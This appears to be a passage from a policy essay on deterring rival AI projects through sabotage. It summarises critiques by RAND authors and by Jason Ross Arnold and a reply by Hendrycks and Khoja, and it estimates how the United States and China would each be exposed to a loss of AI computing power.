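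Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the comparison between AI sabotage and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, while sabotage would have to come first, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone. The victim might regard it as the start of a war. An American president would be unlikely to treat the bombing of a data center in the United States as a routine move in a technological contest.

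In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a government can see a large data center from space but not what the model inside can do, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that AI companies are poorly protected against spies. Their reply is convincing for large projects with thousands of employees, but weaker for a sudden advance that needs little extra computing, because even a well-placed spy might not recognize its importance until the model was finished.

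The two leading countries would be unequally exposed to a loss of computing power. About 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China therefore has less to lose, but the United States has more spare capacity to fall back on. The amount of capacity added each quarter is also doubling about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, losing half of the world's AI computing power would return it to its level nine months earlier. A single developer that lost its main data centers could fall much further behind, unless it could rent others.
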